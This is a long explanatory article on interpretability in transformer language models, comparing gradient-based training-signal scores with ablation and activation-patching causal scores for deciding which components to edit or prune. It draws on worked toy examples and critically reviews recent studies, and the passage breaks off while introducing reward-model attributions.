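# When the parts of a model that are easiest to train are not the parts that cause its behaviour

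## Two ways of choosing which parts of a model matter

In neural network research, localization is the attempt to identify the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, such as recalling a fact or refusing a dangerous request. It is a central task of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Some researchers localize out of scientific curiosity. Others hope to repair a model by changing only the responsible parts, and a mistaken localization could lead them to change the wrong ones.

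One common procedure ranks the parts of a network by how strongly a training objective pushes their weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, to change. Another removes or replaces a part's output and records how the behaviour changes. The two rankings measure different things and can put the same part at opposite ends, but people often treat them as interchangeable.

### The parts of a transformer

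Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a number called a logit for every token that might come next. It then turns the logits into probabilities. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which studies stored facts, uses the example prompt "Paris is located in". A competent model gives "France" a high probability, and we can ask which of its parts cause this.

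The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. For example, a head might copy information about "Paris" to the position of "in", where the model has to produce its answer. Inside a head, two weight matrices (query and key) determine where the information comes from, and two more (value and output) determine what the head copies. The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, which are the MLP's neurons, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

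Neither block overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it. In the formulation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, layer $l$ computes (normalization steps aside)

$$x_l^{\text{mid}} = x_l + \sum_h \text{head}_{l,h}(x_l), \qquad x_{l+1} = x_l^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_l(x_l^{\text{mid}}).$$

The running sum $x$ is the residual stream. This way of looking at transformers goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). What a head adds in layer 3 is still a term of the sum in layer 20, so it can affect any later part directly, and an experimenter can remove one part by dropping its term.

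A component is a separable part of a model, usually an attention head, an MLP or a single weight matrix. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLPs in each of five models with two to four billion weights, or between 229,376 and 350,208 units if single neurons are counted instead. A circuit is a small set of connected components that is enough to reproduce a behaviour.

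### Gradients, fine-tuning and the training-signal score

Training needs a loss, a number that is low when the model does what the trainers want. For the running example, the usual loss is $-\log p(\text{France} \mid \text{Paris is located in})$. It is about 0.1 if the model gives "France" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight in the model, how fast the loss would change if only that weight changed. One backward pass, which runs through the layers from last to first, computes all these rates. Training then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, computes a new gradient, and repeats.

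Fine-tuning is more of the same, applied to a finished model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, describe it as starting from the pretrained weights and repeatedly following the gradient on the new data. Engineers need not let every weight move. They can freeze most of the model and update, say, only the last two layers, which is one of the baselines in that work. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, goes further. It keeps a weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and trains a correction made of two thin matrices,

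$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, with $r$ small. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million weights. With $r = 2$ the correction has 49,152. Hu and colleagues report that ranks of one or two can be enough, though a LoRA run does not simply mimic full fine-tuning at a lower price: Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two leave weight matrices with very different structure.

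Since fine-tuning follows the gradient, it is natural to ask which components have a large one. The training-signal score does this. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, gives it the form

$$G_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i}} \left\lVert \nabla_{W_i} \mathcal{L}_b \right\rVert_F .$$

Here $W_i$ stands for the weights of component $i$, $N_i$ for their number, and $\mathcal{L}_b$ for the loss on the $b$-th of $B$ batches of text. (This $B$ is not the matrix in LoRA.) The double bars denote the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries. Dividing by $\sqrt{N_i}$ stops a large MLP from outranking a small head on size alone.

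A high score means that the loss is steep in that component's weights. The score doesn't measure how far a useful change could go in that direction, and it is an even weaker guide to how much the component contributes to the present output. Ye makes the same distinction between sensitivity to weight changes and contribution to output, but notes that pruning, which deletes parts to make a model smaller, still relies heavily on gradient size. The score also depends on the choice of loss. A loss that rewards "France" and a loss that rewards "Italy" can give different rankings of the same components on the same prompt.

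### Ablation, patching and the causal score

A causal score comes from an intervention. Let $M$ be a measure of the behaviour, for example the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Italy", and let $a_i$ be the activation of component $i$, meaning the vector it adds to the residual stream. Ablation substitutes something uninformative for $a_i$ and lets the rest of the model run as usual:

$$E_i = M(x \mid a_i \leftarrow \tilde a_i) - M(x), \qquad \tilde a_i = 0 \ \text{ or } \ \tilde a_i = \text{the average of } a_i \text{ over many texts}.$$

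If removing one head makes "France" lose its lead over "Italy", that head gets a high causal score. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) uses this method. It ablates each head and MLP in turn by replacing its output with the average. It then ranks them by how far a creativity score falls and compares the top ten with 200 components picked at random.

Ablation is a blunt instrument, however. While the model processes "Paris is located in", its activations also carry the information that the text is English and that a place name should follow, and setting a component to zero can disturb any of this. Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "Rome is located in", and saves the activations. Then the experimenter runs the original prompt again, overwrites the activation of one component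 with the saved one, and looks at the output. In the notation of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, adapted to the example, the effect is

$$\Delta_i = M\big(x_{\text{Paris}} \mid a_i \leftarrow a_i(x_{\text{Rome}})\big) - M(x_{\text{Paris}}).$$

Components that handle English grammar do the same work in both runs, so swapping their activations changes little. Patching picks out the components that process the difference between Paris and Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the method therefore misses components that matter for the answer but don't depend on that difference. For example, a component that makes the answer a country, but doesn't affect which one, would get a low patching score and possibly a high ablation score.

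The direction of copying also matters. Copying a "Rome" activation into the "Paris" run tests whether the original activation was necessary for "France", while copying a "Paris" activation into the "Rome" run tests whether it is sufficient to restore "France". Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two imaginary parts. If the behaviour needs both, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either is enough, restoring one works, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still produces the behaviour. Real models contain such backup components. In one case they cite, backups made up for about 70 per cent of what an ablated component had contributed, so its causal score was less than a third of its ordinary contribution.

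So a causal score always depends on the choices made in measuring it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the behaviour measure or how the prompt was corrupted could change which components looked important. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) adds that testing a model right after removing a part can lead to the opposite conclusion from retraining the model without that part, which matters directly for repairs.

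Patching is also slow, because each component needs its own run of the model. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, therefore proposed an estimate that replaces the separate runs with a gradient:

$$\hat\Delta_i = \nabla_{a_i} M(x_{\text{Paris}}) \cdot \big(a_i(x_{\text{Rome}}) - a_i(x_{\text{Paris}})\big).$$

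Two forward runs and one backward pass give the estimate for every component of the model on a prompt pair. The estimate assumes that the measure $M$ keeps changing at the same rate as a component's activation moves away from its current value. Suppose the activation is 2 for Paris and 5 for Rome, and that near 2, $M$ falls by 0.4 for each unit of increase. The estimate is then $-0.4 \times 3 = -1.2$. If the later layers stop responding once the activation passes 3, the true effect is only $-0.4$. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to this kind of nonlinearity in the rest of the network, which they found is hardly predicted by the curvature of the component's own activation function.

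Attribution patching and the training-signal score are easy to confuse because both use gradients. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient of a behaviour measure with respect to an activation by the difference in that activation between two runs. The result is an estimate of a causal score, though it may be inaccurate. The training-signal score uses the gradient of a loss with respect to weights and involves no intervention on the running model. A reported failure of "gradient attribution" may refer to either method, and the two require different remedies.

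### Three questions that look like one

Suppose an engineer wants the model to complete "Paris is located in" with "Italy". Tests of fact editing often use false targets like this one. The engineer might ask where to make the change, which is really three questions.

One way to choose is to look for the parts that carry the behaviour in the model as it stands, using ablation and patching. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Weight Patching* that a component may look critical because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers, while the weights that implement the capability are elsewhere. To find those weights, they took a base model and a copy fine-tuned to follow instructions, moved the weights of one component at a time from the copy into the base model, and measured how much of the copy's internal representation of the instruction this restored. Their analysis put the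 likely sources in shallow layers, with attention heads in the middle layers gathering and routing the signal. Activation patching in the middle layers would have found components that contribute to the behaviour, but not the weights where fine-tuning had stored the capability.

The training-signal score measures where a small weight change moves a chosen loss most, here the loss on "Italy". The restriction to small changes matters because the gradient describes the model before the first step, and a fine-tuning run may take thousands of steps, each of which changes the gradient for the next.

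An engineer, though, wants to know where a trained change will give the wanted behaviour on new inputs without damage elsewhere. Neither score measures that, so the engineer has to make the change and then test the model. Hase and colleagues test an edited fact in three ways. They check whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt, whether it gives the same answer to a paraphrase such as "Paris is situated in", and whether its answers about neighbouring facts are unchanged, so that it still places Marseille in France. An edit made anywhere in the network can pass the first test and still fail the others.

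Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning suggests that the answer to this last question may have little to do with what a part does before training. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compares LoRA on different components of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Training only the attention matrices worked worse than training only the MLPs, with about 250 million trainable weights in each case, and training both worked no better than training the MLPs alone. Training attention heads seems to be a less effective way to teach the model something new, at least as measured by training loss, but this doesn't imply that the heads are unimportant to what the model already does.

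Damage to other behaviours is a separate problem, because a component that is indispensable to one behaviour may also be indispensable to most others. Li and Subramani found circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks, from addition to school science questions, then ablated each circuit and tested the model on every task. With one common method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits mattered causally for most of the tasks, but they consisted largely of the same MLPs, so retraining these components to change one skill would mean changing parts that many skills share. Circuits made up of individual neurons were far more specific to their tasks, but the neurons varied so much between examples that they hardly described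 the task as a whole.

### Locate, then edit

The most obvious reason people expected one answer to serve for all three questions is an analogy with storage. If certain weights hold the fact that Paris is in France, then changing the fact should mean changing those weights. Hase and colleagues call this a reasonable assumption and trace its influence on the design of editing methods. For instance, the fact editor ROME changes an MLP layer that its designers chose with the help of causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject's name with random noise and then restores clean activations. The idea has since grown into a general programme of finding the responsible components and acting on them to improve the model's safety, skill or efficiency. Zhang and colleagues organize more than 200 papers around this programme.

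Researchers also often use editing to check a localization. They edit the place where they located a behaviour, and count it as confirmation if the behaviour changes. In work on "knowledge neurons", one of the cases that Hase and colleagues discuss, the experimenters turned up or suppressed the neurons they had found and checked whether the model expressed the fact more or less strongly. This test shows that the chosen place has some influence, but not that the edit works better where the localization is stronger, or that the same edit would have failed in a different layer. Without edits at other places, success at the located one is weak evidence for the localization.

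For gradients, the assumption also has a mathematical source. If a change to an activation is small enough, multiplying it by the gradient gives its effect almost exactly, which is why attribution patching works as well as it does. People may therefore also treat the size of a weight gradient alone as a measure of importance that takes little compute. Zhang and colleagues list gradient size among the accepted ways to rank a model's modules, but they class gradients as a local proxy and advise checking the results by intervention.

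Researchers have since tested the assumption in several ways. The most direct is to compute a gradient score and a causal score for every component of one model and correlate them. Researchers who study fact editing make the same edit at many layers and check whether it succeeds where tracing located the fact. Others train only the located parts and compare the result with training only randomly chosen parts of the same size, a control that the older validations lacked. Because nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, some researchers first plant the knowledge in known weights. Others track which components change during training, and some try to repair safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, by changing only the components that seem to produce it.

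## Why training signal and causal effect can disagree: the theory

Simple algebra predicts some of the disagreement between gradient scores and causal scores before anyone runs an experiment.

### Three quantities for one component

As before, $E_i$ is the causal effect of ablating component $i$. To compare it with what training can do, let $\theta_i$ be the component's weights, written as one long vector, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss for the change we want, here the loss on "Italy". Then define

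$$g_i = \lVert \nabla_{\theta_i} \mathcal{L} \rVert, \qquad R_i(\varepsilon) = \max_{\lVert v \rVert \le \varepsilon} \big[ \mathcal{L}(\theta_i) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_i + v) \big].$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient norm, and $R_i(\varepsilon)$ is the largest loss reduction we can get by adding a vector $v$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ to the component's weights, with all other weights fixed.

For a short $v$ the loss is nearly linear, so $\mathcal{L}(\theta_i + v) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta_i) + \nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L} \cdot v$. The dot product is the length of the gradient times the length of $v$ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is most negative when $v$ has the full length $\varepsilon$ and points straight against the gradient. Hence

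$$R_i(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon\, g_i + O(\varepsilon^2).$$

*Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (Leplat, Mayorga and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result for any way of measuring the length of a step. So the gradient norm predicts small-step trainability by construction. The derivation doesn't involve the causal effect, and no inequality ties the causal effect to the gradient norm or to trainability. A new LoRA correction is an example. Hu and colleagues start it at zero, so removing it changes nothing, but its gradient there is large enough for training to begin.

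The score has limits even as a measure of trainability. Ye's version averages the gradient norm over batches of text. If half of the batches push a weight up and the other half push it down, the average is high, although no single step would lower the loss on all the text. The ranking can also depend on how we measure the size of a step. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Spectral Unlearning* that a simplified form of AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, takes the steepest step if we measure a step by its largest change to any single weight. The best gain is then $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If one component has gradient $(3, 4)$ and another has gradient $(6, 0)$, the second has the larger norm, 6 against 5, but the first has the larger sum, 7 against 6.

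### A weight gradient is an activity times an error signal

Suppose a weight matrix $W$ turns an incoming activity $x$ (a row vector) into $y = xW$. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, start from the standard result that

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = x^{\top} e, \qquad e = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y}.$$

The vector $e$ is the error signal that the backward pass carries from the later layers. For a prompt of several tokens, the gradient is the sum of these products over the tokens. For a single token, the gradient's norm is $\lVert x \rVert \lVert e \rVert$.

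The gradient and the output $xW$ both depend on the incoming activity, but the output also depends on the weights, while the gradient depends on the error signal instead. A component with a strong input and tiny weights therefore contributes little but can still have a large gradient.

The same formula tells us how far an edit will carry. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix's response to a new input $x'$ by

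$$x'\,(W_{\text{new}} - W) = -\eta\,(x' \cdot x)\, e.$$

A gradient step on one prompt affects another only in proportion to the overlap between the two prompts' activities at that component. Katz and colleagues describe the step in an MLP as "imprint and shift" because it adds or subtracts copies of the incoming activity in the first matrix and shifts the output of the second towards the target token. If a paraphrase produces a very different incoming activity, the imprint has no effect on it. The gradient norm and the ablation effect are measured only on the original prompt, so neither reflects this overlap.

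### A part that is easy to train and hardly needed

A model with two weights is enough to show the consequences. Let $z$ be the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Italy", and let two parts contribute to it:

$$z = w_A x_A + w_B x_B = 4 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 4.5.$$

If these are the only two answers, the loss on "France" is $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, or 0.011, and the loss on "Italy" is $\log(1 + e^{z})$, or 4.511. Part A supplies nearly all of the logit, but part B has the stronger input.

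| | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to $z$ | 4 | 0.5 |
| Gradient of the "Italy" loss | 0.99 | 4.95 |
| "France" loss after removing the part (0.011 before) | 0.474 | 0.018 |
| Reduction in the weight that takes $z$ to −4.5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| $z$ on a paraphrase with $x_A = 1$, $x_B = 0$, after that edit | −5 | 4 |

B's gradient is five times A's, because both parts receive the same error signal and B's input is five times as large. Lowering $w_B$ by 0.1 reduces the "Italy" loss by 0.493, close to the 0.495 that the first-order rule predicts. The same step in $w_A$ reduces it by only 0.099. An engineer who wants the smallest weight change that makes the model answer "Italy" should choose B.

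On the paraphrase, however, B receives no input, so the edit at B has no effect, $z$ is 4, and the model answers "France" again. The edit at A still works. The same problem can arise even if the engineer doesn't deliberately pick B. If plain gradient descent trains both weights, they change in proportion to their inputs, so $w_B$ moves five times as far as $w_A$. By the time $z$ reaches −4.5, $w_A$ has fallen by only 0.35 and $w_B$ by 1.73, and on the paraphrase $z$ is still about 3.65.

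This result depends on the choice of paraphrase. If the new wording had kept B's input and set A's to 0, the edit at A would have left $z$ at 0.5, with "France" still ahead, and the edit at B would have given −8.5. The input $x_A = 1$, $x_B = 0$ could also come from a prompt about Marseille, where the answer should remain "France" and the edit at A would be the harmful one. The ablation results on the original prompt are identical in all these cases, so we can't use them to decide which edit to prefer.

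The best weights to change may also be upstream of A. Suppose an earlier part computes $x_A$ and A passes it on along with many other signals. Removing A destroys the behaviour, but changing $w_A$ disturbs everything else that A passes on, so the earlier weights are a more precise target. Sun and colleagues' finding that the likely sources lay in shallow layers fits this pattern. But a later layer can sometimes override what an earlier one writes. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares causal tracing with editing success in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the two measures had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

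### The same function with different gradients

A model can often compute exactly the same function with different weights, but its gradients then change. Suppose B's weight is a product $w_B = uv$, like the product of an attention head's value and output matrices. With $u = 0.1$ and $v = 1$, the gradient with respect to $u$ is $5e$. With $u = 0.01$ and $v = 10$, it is $50e$. B contributes 0.5 in both versions, and they give the same output on every input.

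*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves that if each component's paired weights can be rescaled separately, and the components' gradients aren't zero, then rescaling can produce any ranking of the components by gradient norm without changing any output. Attention heads in standard transformers meet the condition. Kim then rescaled heads in trained models. In 66 tests on text classifiers, the top three heads by gradient norm before and after rescaling had a median of one head in common, while the top three by ablation stayed the same in every test.

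The difference can greatly affect pruning. In one sentiment classifier, Kim removed the 22 heads with the smallest gradients, once from the original model and once from a rescaled copy that made identical predictions. The two lists differed in four heads. One pruned model was right 50.92 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing, and the other 94.84 per cent. Kim chose these rescalings deliberately, and published models are only mildly unbalanced, with factors between 0.837 and 1.077 needed to balance their paired weights. Yet even mild rescaling changed some of the choices, with an average top-three overlap of 0.787 in one set of tests.

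The gradient norm still measures trainability after the rescaling. A step of a given length in $u$ now changes the output ten times as much, so an optimizer that takes such steps changes that part faster. But the gradient norm depends on the particular weights that implement a function as well as on the function itself, whereas the causal effect of removing a head depends only on what the head computes.

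One fix is to multiply the gradient by the weight. The rescaling factors then cancel, and the product is a first-order estimate of the causal effect of setting the weight to zero. For the "France" loss in the worked example, the product is $4 \times 0.011 = 0.044$ for A and $0.1 \times 0.055 = 0.0055$ for B. The true increases in loss are 0.463 for A and 0.007 for B. The product ranks A and B correctly, but its estimate for A is about ten times too small.

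### Saturation

The estimate for A is too small because the loss is almost flat at $z = 4.5$, but removing A moves $z$ close to zero, where the loss is much steeper. This is called saturation, where the local slope is close to zero although a large change would have a large effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical guide to attribution methods, gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. The function rises by 0.993 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, but its slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. A method based on the slope there would assign $x$ very little importance.

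In a language model, the loss can saturate. At the output, the error signal for the correct token is its probability minus one. If a model gives "France" a probability of 0.999, almost no error signal reaches any component, however much the answer depends on it. So the more probability a model gives to its usual answer, the smaller the gradients of the loss on that answer. Computing the loss with "Italy" as the target avoids this, because the error signal is then close to its maximum.

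A component can have a small gradient but a large causal effect when part of the network is in a flat region, and attention is the main example. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the score for "Paris" is 10 higher than the other score. The softmax function, which turns scores into attention weights, gives "Paris" a weight of 0.99995, and its slope at that point is about 0.00005. Small changes to the query weights barely move the head's attention, so the gradient for those weights is tiny. Setting the query to zero, however, makes the two scores equal and reduces the weight on "Paris" to one half.

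Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among queries and keys when they compared attribution patching with real patching in Pythia-12B. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly with the replaced query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang instead add a term for the curvature of the whole downstream network and apply it in several small steps between the two activations. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. The intermediate steps matter because the curvature is also close to zero at a fully saturated point, so a correction computed only there would add almost nothing.

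These corrections work because attribution patching has a definite end point, such as the activation from the "Rome" prompt. The gradient norm describes the best small change in any direction, with no definite end point, so calculating it more accurately would not turn it into a causal score.

### Redundancy

Ablation can understate a part's importance when the model has backup components. For example, suppose two parts each contribute 4 to the logit, so that $z = 8$. Removing either one alone raises the loss on "France" by 0.018, but removing both raises it by 0.693, about 19 times the sum of the two single effects. Ye measured a similar excess, by a factor of 14, in small transformers.

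In the example, removing either part lowers $z$ by exactly 4, whether or not the other part is present. The joint effect on the loss exceeds the sum of the single effects only because of the shape of the loss curve. If the experimenter measured $z$ instead of the loss, the joint effect would be 8, the sum of the single effects. Some apparent redundancy therefore depends on how behaviour is measured.

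In other cases the redundancy is visible in the logits. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and has to supply "Mary". Three attention heads normally help to write the name. Ablating all three changed the logit margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Ablating the three together with these backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

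For such cases, Gong and colleagues prove a limit on what any measurement of the intact model can achieve. They construct a model in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant part have the same activation, the same derivative and the same single-ablation effect. No score built from these three numbers can tell the two apart, so the gradient and ordinary ablation both fail. They instead ablate every candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and look for an effect that is larger when the main heads are removed. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score from the intact model.

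Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that backups lie dormant. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they argue that what looks like repair comes from a component that was already counteracting the ablated one. Suppose a head adds 6 to a logit and a later neuron always subtracts a third of whatever the head adds, for a total of 4. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 4 rather than 6, even though nothing has switched on.

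To distinguish the two accounts, they weakened a signal gradually instead of deleting it. A backup that switches on should not respond until the signal has weakened past some threshold, while a counterweight should respond linearly. Across four models that judge statements true or false, 68 of 81 downstream neurons and weight directions had a slope reliably different from zero, and lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at intermediate strengths well. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved as counterweights. This is good evidence against sudden switching in the parts they examined, but they chose most of those parts for having weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for a whole model.

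The dispute matters for gradients because a derivative taken in the intact model could in principle detect a straight-line response, but would be zero for a truly dormant backup. On either account, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a part is unimportant. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a model of redundant storage, and adds that a strong patching effect doesn't prove that a part is necessary.

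### Position in the stack

A component's place in the model also affects its gradient. Early layers receive their error signal along more paths than late ones. Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026), in *CascadeFormer*, call this gradient fan-in asymmetry. For a transformer with $N$ layers, the gradient $e_l$ with respect to the residual stream entering layer $l$ is

$$e_l = e_N + \sum_{k=l}^{N-1} J_k^{\top} e_{k+1},$$

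where the matrix $J_k$ contains the rates at which block $k$'s output responds to its input. The first term comes straight back along the residual stream, and every later block adds another. Counting the output layer as well, they arrive at $N - l + 2$ channels. In a model with 16 layers that makes 17 for the first layer and 2 for the last. The count doesn't fix the norm, because the terms can cancel, but in a transformer with 1.2 billion weights the average gradient norm did fall roughly in a straight line with depth.

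In that model the early layers were also the more important ones. The rank correlation between a layer's share of the gradient, summed over training, and the damage from removing it was 0.62, and in an image classifier it was 0.83. A layer's position can therefore make the two rankings agree or disagree. They disagree when a task depends on late layers, as in Ye's sorting experiments, where gradient norms also fell towards the top of the model.

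Ahmad and colleagues tested whether late layers contribute little because their gradients are small. They rescaled every layer's gradient during training to match the largest, and removing the late layers then mattered even less than before. The researchers infer that the late layers' training signal lacks variety, not size. However, they trained with AdamW, which already divides each weight's update by a running average of its gradient size and so cancels much of a steady rescaling. The experiment shows that equalising gradient norms doesn't make layers equally important, but it is a weaker test of whether larger updates would.

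A second experiment increased the number of paths by running the last four layers of an eight-layer model several times each with shared weights. This raised the last layer's path count from 2 to 20, and the repeated layers became more important than the first four. The result fits the fan-in account, but a layer that runs five times also does more of the model's computation, and that alone could make removing it more harmful.

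The summed gradient norm was useful for pruning whole layers. Removing the two layers with the smallest totals raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 17.9 to 23.2. Removing the layers chosen by weight times gradient raised it to 127.7, even though that score gave the right order in the two-weight example. The summed norm has the advantage of covering all of training, while weight times gradient is computed from a small sample of text at the end.

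The dependence on depth comes partly from the model's design. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) compares transformers that normalize activations at different points in each layer. In the common arrangement, which normalizes only the input to each block, the gradient of an MLP's last matrix grows in proportion to the activations entering that matrix. Normalizing the block's output as well, as Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 do, bounds this growth. Differences in raw gradient norms between layers, or between two models, therefore partly reflect where the normalization is placed.

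## Comparisons of gradient scores and causal scores, component by component

Ye measured how far the gradient and causal rankings disagree in trained models by computing both for every component of small transformers and correlating them.

### Transformers that reverse and sort lists

The models had four layers, each with four attention heads and one MLP, for 20 components in all. Some learned to reverse lists of whole numbers from 1 to 99, and others learned to sort them. The training lists had three to seven numbers and the test lists had eight to eleven. For each model, Ye chose a test length at which it got between 20 and 75 per cent of the lists entirely right. Below 20 per cent, the model had not generalized to longer lists, and above 75 per cent, removing one component changed too little to measure. Ye used ten random seeds to set the starting weights, but one reversal model never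 scored in that range, leaving nine.

The gradient score was the size-adjusted gradient norm, averaged over 50 batches of the longer lists. It covered the matrices that determine what a component adds to the residual stream, but not the query and key matrices. The causal score was the fall in accuracy after Ye replaced a component's output with its average or with zero. Removing a head also removes the effect of its queries and keys, so the two scores don't cover exactly the same weights.

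On reversal, the average rank correlation between gradient scores and causal scores was 0.72 with average-ablation and 0.73 with zero-ablation. A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. On sorting, the averages were 0.27 and 0.34, respectively. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.59 to 0.82 on reversal and from −0.18 to 0.64 on sorting.

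With only 20 components, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.45 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. All nine reversal models meet this threshold, but only three of the ten sorting models do. Ye describes the gradient in the −0.18 model as "actively inversely predictive", which is too strong for a correlation that small. The sorting models' average of 0.27 has a standard error of about 0.08, so it is reliably above zero. The gradient norm was therefore a poor guide to causal importance on sorting, but the ranking was not inverted, despite the word "inverts" in the paper's title. The closest result to an inversion is a correlation of −0.445, from a preliminary check against activation patching in a single model.

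The disagreement had a clear pattern by layer. Ye calls a component a "gradient bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by causal score, and a "hidden hero" if it ranks at least six places lower. Across the ten sorting models, 21 of the 40 second-layer heads were bloats and one was a hero. In the last layer, 17 of 40 were heroes and none were bloats. The average gradient norm per layer was 0.139, 0.172, 0.093 and 0.052 from first to last, so depth alone accounts for a good deal of a head's gradient rank, roughly as expected from gradient fan-in. Correlations within each layer would show whether the norm carries information beyond depth, but Ye reports only correlations over all 20 components.

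Ye also argues that particular heads keep their roles across seeds. One last-layer head was a hero in seven of ten models, and two second-layer heads were each bloats in six. But the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, so a head's number has no meaning across seeds. About half of all second-layer heads were bloats, so six out of ten is unremarkable. If we assign the 17 heroes at random to the last layer's four heads, at least one head is a hero in seven or more models about one time in five. The results support the layer pattern well, but they don't show that single heads have stable roles.

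### What happened when the components were gone

To test the categories, Ye removed the two most extreme heroes together and, separately, the two most extreme bloats. In the reversal models, removing the heroes lowered accuracy by 36.4 points on average, and removing the bloats lowered it by 10.1. Much of this difference follows from the definition, because a component only counts as a hero if its causal rank is far above its gradient rank. In the sorting models, removing the heroes lowered accuracy by 13.9 points and removing the bloats lowered it by 25.4, though results varied widely between seeds (the standard deviation for the bloats was 23.2). An engineer who used the gradient ranking to choose which of these two pairs to remove would have picked the heroes, which was the less harmful choice on sorting, the task where that ranking was supposed to fail. The 36.4 figure appears in the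 abstract directly after the account of redundancy in sorting, but it comes from reversal, where the two rankings agree best.

Ye explains the sorting result by redundancy. Removing a single bloat caused an average loss of 3.1 points, while removing all of a model's bloats together caused a loss of 43.8. The ten sorting models had 35 bloat heads, or 3.5 per model, so adding up the single effects predicts a loss of about 11 points. The joint loss is about four times that. The paper describes the joint loss as 14 times more damage than the individual results predict, but it gets 14 by dividing by the average loss from *one* component, and removing several components should do several times as much damage even if they don't interact. The factor of 19 in the toy calculation with two redundant parts was relative to the sum of the single effects, so the comparable figure for these models is 4.

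A fourfold excess is still evidence that the bloats back one another up, but this evidence has two weaknesses. First, accuracy here counts a list as wrong if a single number is wrong, so several disturbances that are harmless separately can together make the answer wrong, even without any backup. Second, removing 3.5 components removes about a sixth of the model, and without a comparison that removes equally many random components, we can't tell how much of the collapse is specific to bloats. The joint losses also varied from 10 points in one model to 73 in another.

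An earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, reported that removing high-gradient components could improve accuracy. In the May version, removing them lowers average accuracy on both tasks. The exceptions are two sorting models, in which removing single bloats raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 and 0.5 points. Ye expects the gap between gradient and causal scores to widen in larger models because their computations are more complex and more redundant. This is a conjecture, since the experiments cover only two toy tasks and no pretrained language model. The paper lists a replication in GPT-2 or LLaMA as future work.

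### Direct contributions in reward models

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found even lower correlations in much larger models, but with a different score. The models were reward models, which read a prompt and an answer and output a single number for the answer's quality. Developers use such numbers to train chatbots towards answers that people prefer. The number is a linear function of the final residual stream, so apart from normalization it splits exactly into one term per component:

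$$r = b + w \cdot x_0 + \sum_i w \cdot a_i .$$

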